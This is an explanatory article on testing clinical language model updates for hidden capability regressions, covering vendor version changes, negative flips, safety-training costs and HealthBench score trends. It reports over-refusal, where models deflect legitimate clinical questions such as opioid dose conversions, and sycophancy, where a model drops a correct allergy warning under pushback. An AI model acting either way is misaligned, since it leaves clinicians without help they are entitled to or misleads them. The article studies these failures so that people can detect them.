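# Validating updates to clinical language models for hidden capability regressions

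## What a model update changes and how a loss can stay hidden

A clinical language model is a large language model used for health tasks. A large language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Hospitals use clinical language models to summarise patient records, draft replies to patients' messages, translate reports and look up evidence. Most build on a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

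Foundation models change often. Microsoft's published schedule for the models on its cloud dates GPT-5 to August 2025, GPT-5.1 to November, GPT-5.2 to December, GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and GPT-5.5 to April, five versions in under nine months. By October 2026, OpenAI was recommending the GPT-6 family to developers.

A new version usually scores higher overall than the one before it, and it can still do worse at something the old version did well. A task that the old version did well and the new version does worse is a capability regression. One changed answer may be chance; the term applies to a recognisable piece of work, such as reading doses off a discharge letter. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a comparison of models on cancer treatment decisions, reports a regression between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and recommends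 re-evaluating every update before it replaces its predecessor in a clinical setting. (Performance can also drift with no update at all, when patients or guidelines change.)

### Three routes into a hospital

Staff can use a general model directly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, with Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai and HCA Healthcare among the first customers (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, hospital administrators decide who may use the product, whether its clinical search is on and which hospital systems it connects to. The product selects medical sources automatically for each question and runs on OpenAI's "latest healthcare-optimized models"; the page lists no setting for staying on an older one. A hospital has more control if it reaches the same models through its own cloud account. *Evaluating a large language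 model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes one such arrangement, an in-house chat tool on Microsoft's Azure cloud where staff chose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This kind of account allows version pinning, which keeps a product on one dated version of a model until the product's owner chooses to change it.

Many hospitals instead buy a product from a vendor, often Epic, which makes electronic health record software. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found seven studies of AI-drafted patient replies in live use, and all seven tested GPT-4 inside Epic's system. With such products, both the vendor and the model's developer can change the tool, and the hospital may control neither the model nor its prompt. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) reports on an Epic tool that summarised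 patients' notes for 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York. Users could not see the exact model version, though Epic's documents pointed to GPT-4-turbo. The hospital could not edit the prompt and had to ask the vendor for changes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic summary tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A good result at one hospital may therefore come from a different model than the one another hospital is using.

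A hospital can also download a publicly available open-weight model and run it itself. University Hospital Bonn does this for a staff of over 10,000. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital chose the model, the software that runs it and the method of compressing it to fit one server. None of these changes until the hospital changes it. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) counts this as a main advantage of a local model, along with freedom from a vendor's retirement dates. However, the hospital takes on packaging, monitoring, upgrades and tuning, as *EHRSummarizer* (2026) points out, and it must find its own regressions when it upgrades.

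Buyers of a hosted model or a vendor's product have less information. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that some vendors of continuously updated systems do not even disclose a precise version identifier. According to *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, local teams often cannot inspect the model, control its settings or reliably detect an unannounced version change. A tool that passed its pilot may therefore behave differently by the time patients use it.

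### How post-training shapes the answers

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Training sets them in stages. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual stages as next-word prediction, fine-tuning on examples, instruction tuning and alignment. After the long stage of next-word prediction, a model can continue almost any text, but it may answer a question with more questions because lists of questions are common in its training text. All the later stages are called post-training.

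Developers first show the model many requests paired with good answers, which teaches it to answer requests. Next, in preference training, the model produces several answers to the same question, people or another model in their place pick the best one, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. Safety training uses similar methods for a narrower purpose, rewarding the model for refusing, redirecting or softening answers that the developer judges harmful. Medical models are usually general models that have had some or all of this training and are then trained further on medical text and examples.

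A language model uses the same weights for every task, so developers cannot isolate its knowledge of drug doses while they adjust its tone. Training that makes it more careful about overdoses in conversations with the public may also change its answers to a toxicologist. If raters prefer short, warm replies, the model learns to write them, even when a caveat would contain the useful information. When preference or safety training reduces ability on other tasks, researchers call the loss an alignment tax.

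### What an update can alter

The obvious change in an update is new weights, which do not always come with a new name. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found different performance from the July and October 2024 releases of a model that Anthropic called Claude 3.5 both times. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI updated "chat-latest" without changing the label, which refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers its subscribers, including business and enterprise users.

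Several other parts can change while the weights stay fixed. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or vendor places ahead of every user's question. Adding one sentence about brevity could shorten every summary in a hospital. Safety filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and a stricter one can block a query about opioid doses before the model receives it. Many medical products also have a retrieval component, which searches a library of documents and passes the best matches to the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the individual queries that get worse when an independently trained retrieval component replaces the old one.

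An update can also change the serving software, which runs the model and controls settings such as the maximum length of an answer, the degree of compression and the amount of randomness. For models in general release, Microsoft promises fixed weights and security patches that do not affect outputs. It makes no such promise for preview models, whose weights and software may both change. Settings can also be removed. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", which many testers set to zero to get repeatable answers.

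*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a paper on dietary advice, calls for repeat testing after changes to the model, prompt policy, retrieval, clinical guidance, safety rules or workflow. It accepts a partial test only where the change is isolated and cannot affect clinical decisions. This strict rule seems right in principle, but it depends on someone telling the hospital about the change.

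Sometimes a hospital has to update because the supplier withdraws the version it uses. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and after retirement, requests to that model fail. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. GPT-5 users got six months, from June 11 to December 11, 2026, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 users got three, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027.

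Microsoft gives cloud customers with a standard deployment three options. The deployment can upgrade whenever a new default version appears, upgrade when its current version expires, or never upgrade automatically, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it upgraded customers on its regional "Standard" service to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available on that service before the upgrade, so a hospital that wanted to try it beforehand had to use another type of deployment. Pinning a version therefore gives anyone renting a model time to test, but does not avoid the update.

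### Four failures that look alike in a score

If the new version scores zero on a test question that the old version answered correctly, the drop may have any of four causes, and each needs a different repair.

An update may remove knowledge from the model. For example, a doctor might ask whether a patient on methotrexate can take trimethoprim for a urinary infection. The old version's answer included a warning about bone marrow suppression, but the new version's answer is that the combination is safe, however the doctor words the question. The hospital can keep the old version for this use or supply the missing fact through retrieval, but changing the tone of the prompt is unlikely to restore the knowledge.

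An updated model may retain knowledge but withhold it. For example, a palliative care nurse asks how to convert a patient's oral morphine to an injected dose, and the new version declines to discuss opioid dosing and suggests a pharmacist. Deflecting a legitimate question is called over-refusal. Hedging has the same effect when an answer carries so many qualifications that it gives no usable dose. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) isolates this problem by leaving a finished model's answers unchanged and adding only the option to decline, so any correct answer that disappears must have been withheld. The method then sets the threshold for declining by how many correct answers would be lost. The nurse can at least see that an answer is missing, while the doctor with the methotrexate patient has no sign of a problem.

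The user may also talk the model out of a correct answer. For example, the new version rightly advises against amoxicillin for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, then agrees when the user says that amoxicillin is a different drug. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines this failure as abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information, and distinguishes it from correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence, which is desirable. As the title indicates, training too hard against the failure may also make a model less likely to correct itself when given evidence.

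A test made of single, neutral questions will miss this failure, and so may a test run through a different interface from the one staff use. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable in ChatGPT, the fault never appeared in the version that developers reach through the programming interface (API). A hospital whose staff used ChatGPT would have missed the fault if it had tested only through the API.

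Lastly, an automatic grader may mark a correct answer wrong because it relies on simple rules. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, graded school mathematics by taking the number after a final marker or, if there was no marker, the last number in the reply. If a clinical test used this rule, the old version might answer with only a creatinine clearance of 42 mL per minute and be marked correct. The new version might give the same figure, add that the patient needs a repeat test in 7 days, and be marked wrong because the grader would take 7 as the answer. Answers that run past a length limit cause a similar problem, and Sheng and Lu excluded them because a cut-off answer is marked wrong even if it would have been right. A doctor reading the screen would lose nothing in either case. But a program that copies the last number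 into the patient's record would copy the wrong one, so a format change is worth checking even after the grader is fixed.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The new version gets 90 questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 70 wrong that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
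| Old version right | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 80% to 82%, a small improvement on average, but 70 answers that were right are now wrong. The two scores alone don't show this loss. Researchers call each of these answers a negative flip, and their share the negative flip rate. Here the rate is 7% of all questions, or 8.75% of those the old version got right.

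The change in score equals gains minus losses, divided by the number of questions. Twenty gains with no losses would also raise the score by 2 points, and so would 200 gains with 180 losses, so the score alone does not distinguish these updates.

Losses can also be concentrated in one type of question. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions concern drug doses for children, and the old version got 45 of them right. If 20 of the 70 losses fall in that group and none of the gains do, accuracy on children's doses drops from 90% to 50%. A paediatric ward would have good reason to call this a capability regression, but it would not show in overall accuracy, which still rises by 2 points.

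These numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real updates. In one test question, Sheng and Lu asked two generations of Qwen, an open-weight model from China, to name the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted such reversals in a task outside medicine, judging whether a document answers a search query. With one of its prompts, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 brought a regression rate of 6.7%. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, so returning to the old version can also cause harm once people depend on the new one. The study also found that regression rates fell gradually as models matured, but this trend is little help in predicting the effect of any particular update.

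### What clinicians have learned about the old version

People who work with a tool every day learn where it fails. In Nowak and colleagues' Bonn pilot, 22 radiologists used a language model for a week on ten kinds of text work. They reported no critical errors in translating reports or simplifying them for patients. Of the 16 who used it to draft conclusions from findings, three saw at least one critical error. A sensible radiologist using that model would check the conclusions closely and skim the translations. If a new version made the same total number of errors but more of them in translations, the radiologist may miss them by skimming.

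*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested this effect. Participants worked through 150 rounds with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, and at round 75 the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time. Joint performance improved when the new system remained reliable where the old one had been, but fell when it introduced errors in areas where participants had learned to trust it, even though its advice was more accurate overall. The experiment used a simple classifier rather than a language model, and nobody's treatment depended on it, but the same effect can occur whenever users have stopped checking the parts that used to be right.

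Silberlust and colleagues surveyed clinicians at NYU Langone, and 22.7% said they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had the AI summary. Users of the tool reported errors, including a summary that wrongly described a patient as not being on anticoagulants.

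## Controlled experiments on safety and preference training

Because an update can alter several things at once, comparing two releases of a commercial model cannot show which change caused a loss. In a controlled experiment, researchers start with one set of weights, train them further, and give the model the same test before and after. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training, defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's score after that training. A model that goes from 60% to 55% has a safety tax of 5 points on that test, though the same training may leave another skill unchanged or improve it.

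*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Most experiments since then have measured mathematics, science or general language skills. Very few have measured medical knowledge directly before and after safety training.

### The training objective

OpenAI described the standard method of preference training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement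 learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

The last stage looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_{\text{new}}(z)\right]$$

*x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, E is an average over many cases, and *r* is the reward model's score for the answer. The fraction compares the probability that the model in training (π with the label "new") produces that answer with the probability that the starting model does. If the probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the new model becomes more likely than the starting model to produce the answer, and β sets its strength. In the last term, *z* is a passage of ordinary pretraining text. This term is larger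 when the model still predicts such text well, and γ sets its weight.

If β is 0.1, the penalty for making an answer ten times as likely is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. In this kind of reward model, a reward lead of 0.23 means raters prefer the answer by odds of about 5 to 4. A slight preference for shorter replies can therefore make a short reply ten times as likely before the penalty outweighs the gain. Raters' preferences also vary, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

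The penalty measures changes in the model's answers only on prompts in the training set. If those prompts rarely mention children's drug doses, the model's answers on that subject can change a good deal while barely increasing the penalty.

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training because models trained without it had become worse on public language tests. This reduced the declines and barely affected raters' preferences. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so OpenAI would not have detected a regression from the ratings alone.

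*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) offers a simpler repair for models trained with this recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It averages the model's weights from before and after preference training. According to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, preference training had reduced ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and averaging worked best of the remedies compared. The proposed explanation is that models trained for similar tasks rely on compatible features, so the average can draw on a wider range of them. The supporting theory covers classification, which is simpler than writing text. A hospital with its own open-weight model could try averaging, since it holds both sets of weights.

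### A large loss in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured losses. It studied three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. All three had 32 billion weights and came from the same Qwen model, but each had learned to reason from different data.

Huang and colleagues safety-trained each model with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The models learned only by imitating these responses, with no reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same short reasoning and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The researchers then measured accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

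For the model called s1.1-32B, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after DirectRefusal and to 56.3% after SafeChain. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% and 30.8% respectively. The original Qwen model, before any reasoning training, had averaged 40.8%. A thousand refusals had therefore wiped out everything the model gained from learning to reason, and more. The results for all three models on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, show how much the tax varied:

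| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek32B lost only about 1 point of accuracy after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model generated the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote. DeepSeek32B's safety also improved less than s1.1-32B's did with the same examples. LIMO32B had the worst outcome, losing 8 points of accuracy while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly.

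These results conflict with an earlier report by Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, that training on it improved reasoning on some tests. Findings on length also conflict. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which safety examples with shorter working gave a better balance of safety and reasoning, whereas Huang and colleagues' shortest examples did the most damage to reasoning. Small tests may explain part of the conflict. One of the three, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. But chance cannot explain the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% on the 500 problems of MATH500 after training on DirectRefusal.

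The main comparison has no control model trained for the same five rounds on harmless examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the refusals and how much from intensive further training of any kind. Later methods try to avoid the loss. Some freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, while *SAVeR²* chooses examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check.

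### Medical models before and after training

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing what a hospital would want to know. The researchers trained three medical models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help faking a clinical trial result. They used up to 900 medical examples, up to 900 general ones, or both. After training on all 1,800 examples, Medalpaca-7B's harmfulness score on general harmful requests fell by 2.55 points on a five-point scale.

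Han and colleagues also gave the models four medical tests before and after safety training. MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and MedMCQA has 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA has 500 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, and the fourth test has 1,871 questions on medical subjects from MMLU, a general exam. The researchers concluded that safety training had preserved medical performance.

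This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who trained their models very differently. They changed every weight, in five passes through the examples. Han and colleagues made three passes and trained only a small add-on to part of each model, which may be why so little else changed. Han and colleagues also used multiple-choice medical tests, with three worked examples before each question. A model that had begun to deflect open questions about drug doses might still pick the right letter. The result is good evidence that light safety training need not erase exam knowledge, but weaker evidence about how the models would answer a clinician.

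*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models deflected harmless prompts by answering cautiously or refusing. The researchers trained four models of 3 to 8 billion weights in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the model answered medical prompts, a judge model labelled every answer as accepting, cautious or refusing, and preference training favoured answers whose label suited the prompt.

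After one training cycle, with each model judging its own answers, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a medical version of Meta's Llama, rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but its rate of wrongful refusals also rose, from 17% to 79%. About a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so a program that refused everything would score about 0.75 for safety, higher than any of the four models before training. Nghiem and colleagues also define a combined measure that gives 60% of the weight to safety and 40% to answering harmless prompts. Meditron-8B's score on that measure fell from about 0.67 to 0.57.

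Safety scores also rose for the two Llama models, but without over-refusal on this scale; the change in their wrongful refusals ranged from a 44% fall to a 25% rise. Training with an untuned Llama judge produced models with fewer wrongful refusals but lower safety scores than training with a judge fine-tuned to copy GPT-4o-mini's labels. These measures cover willingness to answer, not medical knowledge, so they cannot show whether Meditron-8B still had the medical knowledge to answer the questions it refused.

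Other experiments measure medical knowledge after reinforcement learning or preference training unrelated to safety. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, taught a 32-billion-parameter model to reason through medical cases by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning with about 32,000 multiple-choice questions. The reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6% on a harder set of MMLU medical questions, from 86.9% to 87.1% on MedQA and from 77.6% to 79.6% on PubMedQA, but lowered it from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA.

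On the usual MedMCQA set of 4,183 questions, that fall means about 17 fewer correct answers. Chance error in a single score on a test of that size is about 0.7 percentage points, so the loss may be due to chance, as may the 10-question gain on PubMedQA. But about 11% of MedMCQA's answers are dosages, and the model could have lost more than 17 correct answers on those questions while gaining some on others.

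Adly and colleagues blame the fall on training that favours the long explanations people like, whereas MedMCQA mostly tests quick recall of facts. But the rewards in their run came from fixed rules, not people. The model earned a point for the right answer, and a length rule favoured short correct answers over long ones. They also set β to zero, which removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That may have made a fall more likely, but only a second run with the penalty on could show whether it did.

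Adly and colleagues also write that safety and preference alignment has reduced diagnostic accuracy in medical studies. They cite no study for this, although they cite sources for similar claims just before it. There is no original result to check, so the statement should not count as evidence.

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.1 billion weights to prefer right answers to wrong ones on medical questions. Average accuracy on four tests rose slightly, from 37.0% to 38.4%. The text mentions a slight regression on MMLU, but the results table shows a rise from 29.7% to 32.4%. A model this small knows little medicine to begin with (its final MedQA score was 28.1%, and guessing would score 25%), and the training rewarded exactly what the tests measured. Neither is true when a developer trains a large commercial model to be more cautious.

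Finished medical models usually combine several kinds of training, which makes the effect of any one kind hard to isolate. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) built four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on 2 million examples, merging the results with related models, and then applying preference training for safety. About 400,000 of the examples were general ones meant to stop the models forgetting ordinary language skills, much as OpenAI had mixed in pretraining text. Measuring any capability lost in the safety stage would require comparing the merged model with the final one, because a comparison with the original Llama or Qwen would mix the effects of all three stages.

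Medical training can also weaken safety. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests about subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests, while a medical version of it called UltraMedical did so for 61.2%. The rate for another medical version was only 4.8%, so the damage depends on how the developer trains the model. The 8-billion-parameter Aloe model gave unsafe answers to 23.9%, even though its training included a safety stage. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model should therefore repeat the safety tests as well as the medical ones.

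### Why ability falls

One proposed cause is interference. Each training example slightly raises or lowers the model's weights. If learning to refuse poisoning questions pushes many weights one way, and recalling antidote doses depends on pushing them the other way, progress on the first task undoes some of the second. Researchers can test for this by calculating the cosine similarity between the two tasks' weight changes, which is negative when the changes oppose each other. Adly and colleagues offer interference as one explanation for their MedMCQA result, but they don't report this measurement for their own run.

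Training can also restrict what a model writes without removing its underlying abilities. In one of Adly and colleagues' early runs, a penalty for long answers cut the average length from 1,428 tokens (words or parts of words) to 245, though the average later rose to 465. Some of the short answers were poorly written and contained apparent fabrications. DirectRefusal may have had a similar effect on Huang and colleagues' models. After training on 1,000 examples with the same brief reasoning, a model may stop too early on a mathematics problem that it could have solved with longer reasoning.

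Such effects can appear and disappear during a single training run. Around step 526 of its reinforcement learning, Gazal-R1 began to bold nearly every word and add meaningless phrases, and its reasoning became inconsistent. It recovered with further training, so the quality of an update can depend on the step at which the developer stops.

The third explanation, learned over-refusal, fits Meditron-8B's behaviour best. The model may or may not still have the knowledge intact when it refuses. Safety training might change a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, describe this as a hypothesis tied to particular models and methods. A hospital would have to test it for each update.

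### Telling lost knowledge from withheld knowledge

The simplest test is forced choice. A tester can give the model the palliative care nurse's question about converting oral morphine to an injected dose, list four possible doses and ask for only a letter. If the new version picks the right dose as often as the old one did, it probably still has the knowledge but leaves it out of its usual answers. If it picks the right dose less often, as expected in the methotrexate example, the knowledge has probably degraded.

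If accuracy on open questions about opioid conversion falls from 80% to 50% while forced-choice accuracy stays at 85%, most of the loss is withholding, and a change to the prompt may recover it. Forced-choice scores need a correction for guessing. If a model can identify a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 70% means it can identify about 60%. Some models also choose particular letters more often, so the tester should shuffle the options. Even then, recognising the right dose in a list is easier than producing it, so a good forced-choice score does not guarantee a good open answer.

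A tester can score a model without using its written reply by measuring how likely the model is to produce each option and counting the most likely one as its answer. Rahman and colleagues scored their model this way, so refusals and odd formatting could not affect the result. Preference training made the average log-probability gap between right and wrong answers 5.2 times as wide, but average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Because the gap can grow this much with little gain in accuracy, a tester should mainly check whether the right option still ranks first and treat changes in the gap as secondary.

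Brief retraining is the most demanding of the three. The tester briefly trains a copy of the new version on harmless questions with direct answers, leaving out every fact in the test. If the missing answers return, the model must still have held them, since the training did not supply them. This can work because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are not overtly malicious, according to earlier findings cited by Li and colleagues. For the same reason, the retrained copy should not be used for patient care.

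If retraining the updated model on a few hundred examples restores a large loss, the knowledge was probably there all along, because facts are hard to add by accident, at least in a very small model. Rahman and colleagues trained such a model on about 1.26 billion tokens of medical text, and its average score on three tests moved from 29.9% to 30.0%. Otherwise, the loss may be real, or the retraining may have been too short. The old version should go through the same retraining as a control, because if it improves just as much, the retraining has only given both models practice.

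Brief retraining requires access to the model's weights, and measuring answer probabilities requires an interface that reports them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can use all three tests, but one that buys a finished product can often use only forced choice. Even forced choice may fail if the vendor's safety filter blocks the question.

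## Health benchmark scores across successive releases

Most of the controlled experiments on safety training used small open-weight models. Hospitals rely mainly on large commercial models, whose developers publish scores for each release but rarely publish test results from before and after a single stage of training. Comparing release scores shows how a product changed but not what caused the change.

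OpenAI has published one such series for health in its system cards, the documents it releases with each major model to report test results and known weaknesses. In the cards from March to September 2026, ChatGPT's health scores fell and then rose considerably.

### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with several turns, each with its own scoring criteria. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria, which cover qualities such as accuracy, communication and referring people for care when needed. Each criterion carries points, and some carry negative points for things a reply should not contain. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided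 by the maximum possible.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The criteria might give 8 points for asking the baby's age, 7 for explaining when to go to hospital and 5 for explaining how to take a temperature, and deduct 6 for suggesting aspirin. A reply that gives both explanations but suggests aspirin and never asks the baby's age earns 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30 on a scale of 100.

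OpenAI also reports scores on two variants, HealthBench Hard, which uses difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, which counts only criteria that several physicians agreed on. A separate test, HealthBench Professional, is closer to a hospital's needs because it covers the ways clinicians use a model. GPT-5.4 grades this test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model.

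Automatic grading lets OpenAI rescore every old model whenever it releases a new one, a task that would take physicians months. However, a change to the grader or the test software can move a score even if the model has not changed. OpenAI's grader may also favour the style of OpenAI's own models. Such a bias matters less when comparing two OpenAI models than when comparing an OpenAI model with a competitor's.

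Long answers create another problem, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Since May 2026, OpenAI has corrected for this, using a method described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how much the score rose with length, and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-p\times\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

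*L* is the average length of a reply in characters, and *p* is the penalty for each 500 characters above 2,000. The penalty is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on Hard and 0.20 on Consensus. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, had a raw score of 40.7 on HealthBench Professional with replies averaging 2,775 characters. The extra 775 characters lower its score by 2.3 points, to 38.4.

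Adjusting for response length can turn a drop in a benchmark score into a gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the raw HealthBench score fell from 58.4 for GPT-5.5 to 55.6 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's replies were about 550 characters shorter, and the length-adjusted score rose from 56.5 to 57.0. The adjusted score is a fair measure of how much useful content a model fits into a given space, but a shorter reply may still omit a warning the patient needs. A hospital comparing two versions should therefore look at both scores.

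### A small fall after an update to tone

In March 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, with GPT-5.3 Instant. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the update focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Users had complained that the old model refused questions it could safely answer and sounded preachy. For example, when asked about the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, the old model began by listing what it would not calculate, while the new one began with the physics.

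OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On an internal test of high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the hallucination rate fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it could not.

The HealthBench score, by contrast, fell from 55.4 to 54.1, with smaller falls on Hard (26.8 to 25.9) and Consensus (95.8 to 95.3). Shorter answers cannot explain the result, because average length rose slightly, from 2,101 to 2,140 characters. OpenAI described the new model's performance as slightly worse. A buyer might reasonably have accepted a loss of 1.3 points in exchange for fewer refusals and fewer false statements.

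The same card also lists the behaviours that changed by more than 2 points on the consensus criteria:

| Behaviour | Change from GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---:|
| Asking for context when important information is missing | +4.4 |
| Hedging when the uncertainty cannot be resolved | +4.0 |
| Accuracy when local health care may matter but this is not obvious | −5.5 |
| Asking for context before a referral | −10.1 |

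The largest drop is in gathering context before referring a user for care. If a user reports a bad headache, the right advice may depend on whether it came on suddenly or follows the user's usual pattern. A model that gives advice without this information may send a person with an ordinary migraine to an emergency department. Weaker handling of local context could affect a user who asks about a fever without mentioning that they live where malaria is common.

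The overall Consensus score averages many behaviours, so it fell by only half a point despite these losses. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations behind each behaviour, and a 10-point change across 100 conversations could owe much more to chance than the same change across 1,000. The list also leaves out every change below 2 points. Even so, the breakdown is more useful to a hospital than the overall score. For example, it would show a hospital that planned to use the model to advise patients on where to seek care what to test first.

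### A larger fall on clinicians' questions

The March card had no scores for HealthBench Professional. They appeared in May, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant and published results for three older models as a comparison:

| Model | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, adjusted | Professional, raw | Mean length on Professional (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 2,973 |
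| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 2,872 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 2,775 |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3, the adjusted HealthBench score rose by one point and then fell back to its starting value. Over the same two updates, the adjusted HealthBench Professional score fell by 4.7 points, an eighth of its original value. Someone tracking only HealthBench would have missed this decline in the models' performance on the work clinicians give them.

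Scores fell by 1.9 points, then by 2.8. Each release might have passed a test that allowed a 3-point loss from its immediate predecessor, but the second would have failed the same test against GPT-5.1. This build-up of small accepted losses is called bio-creep.

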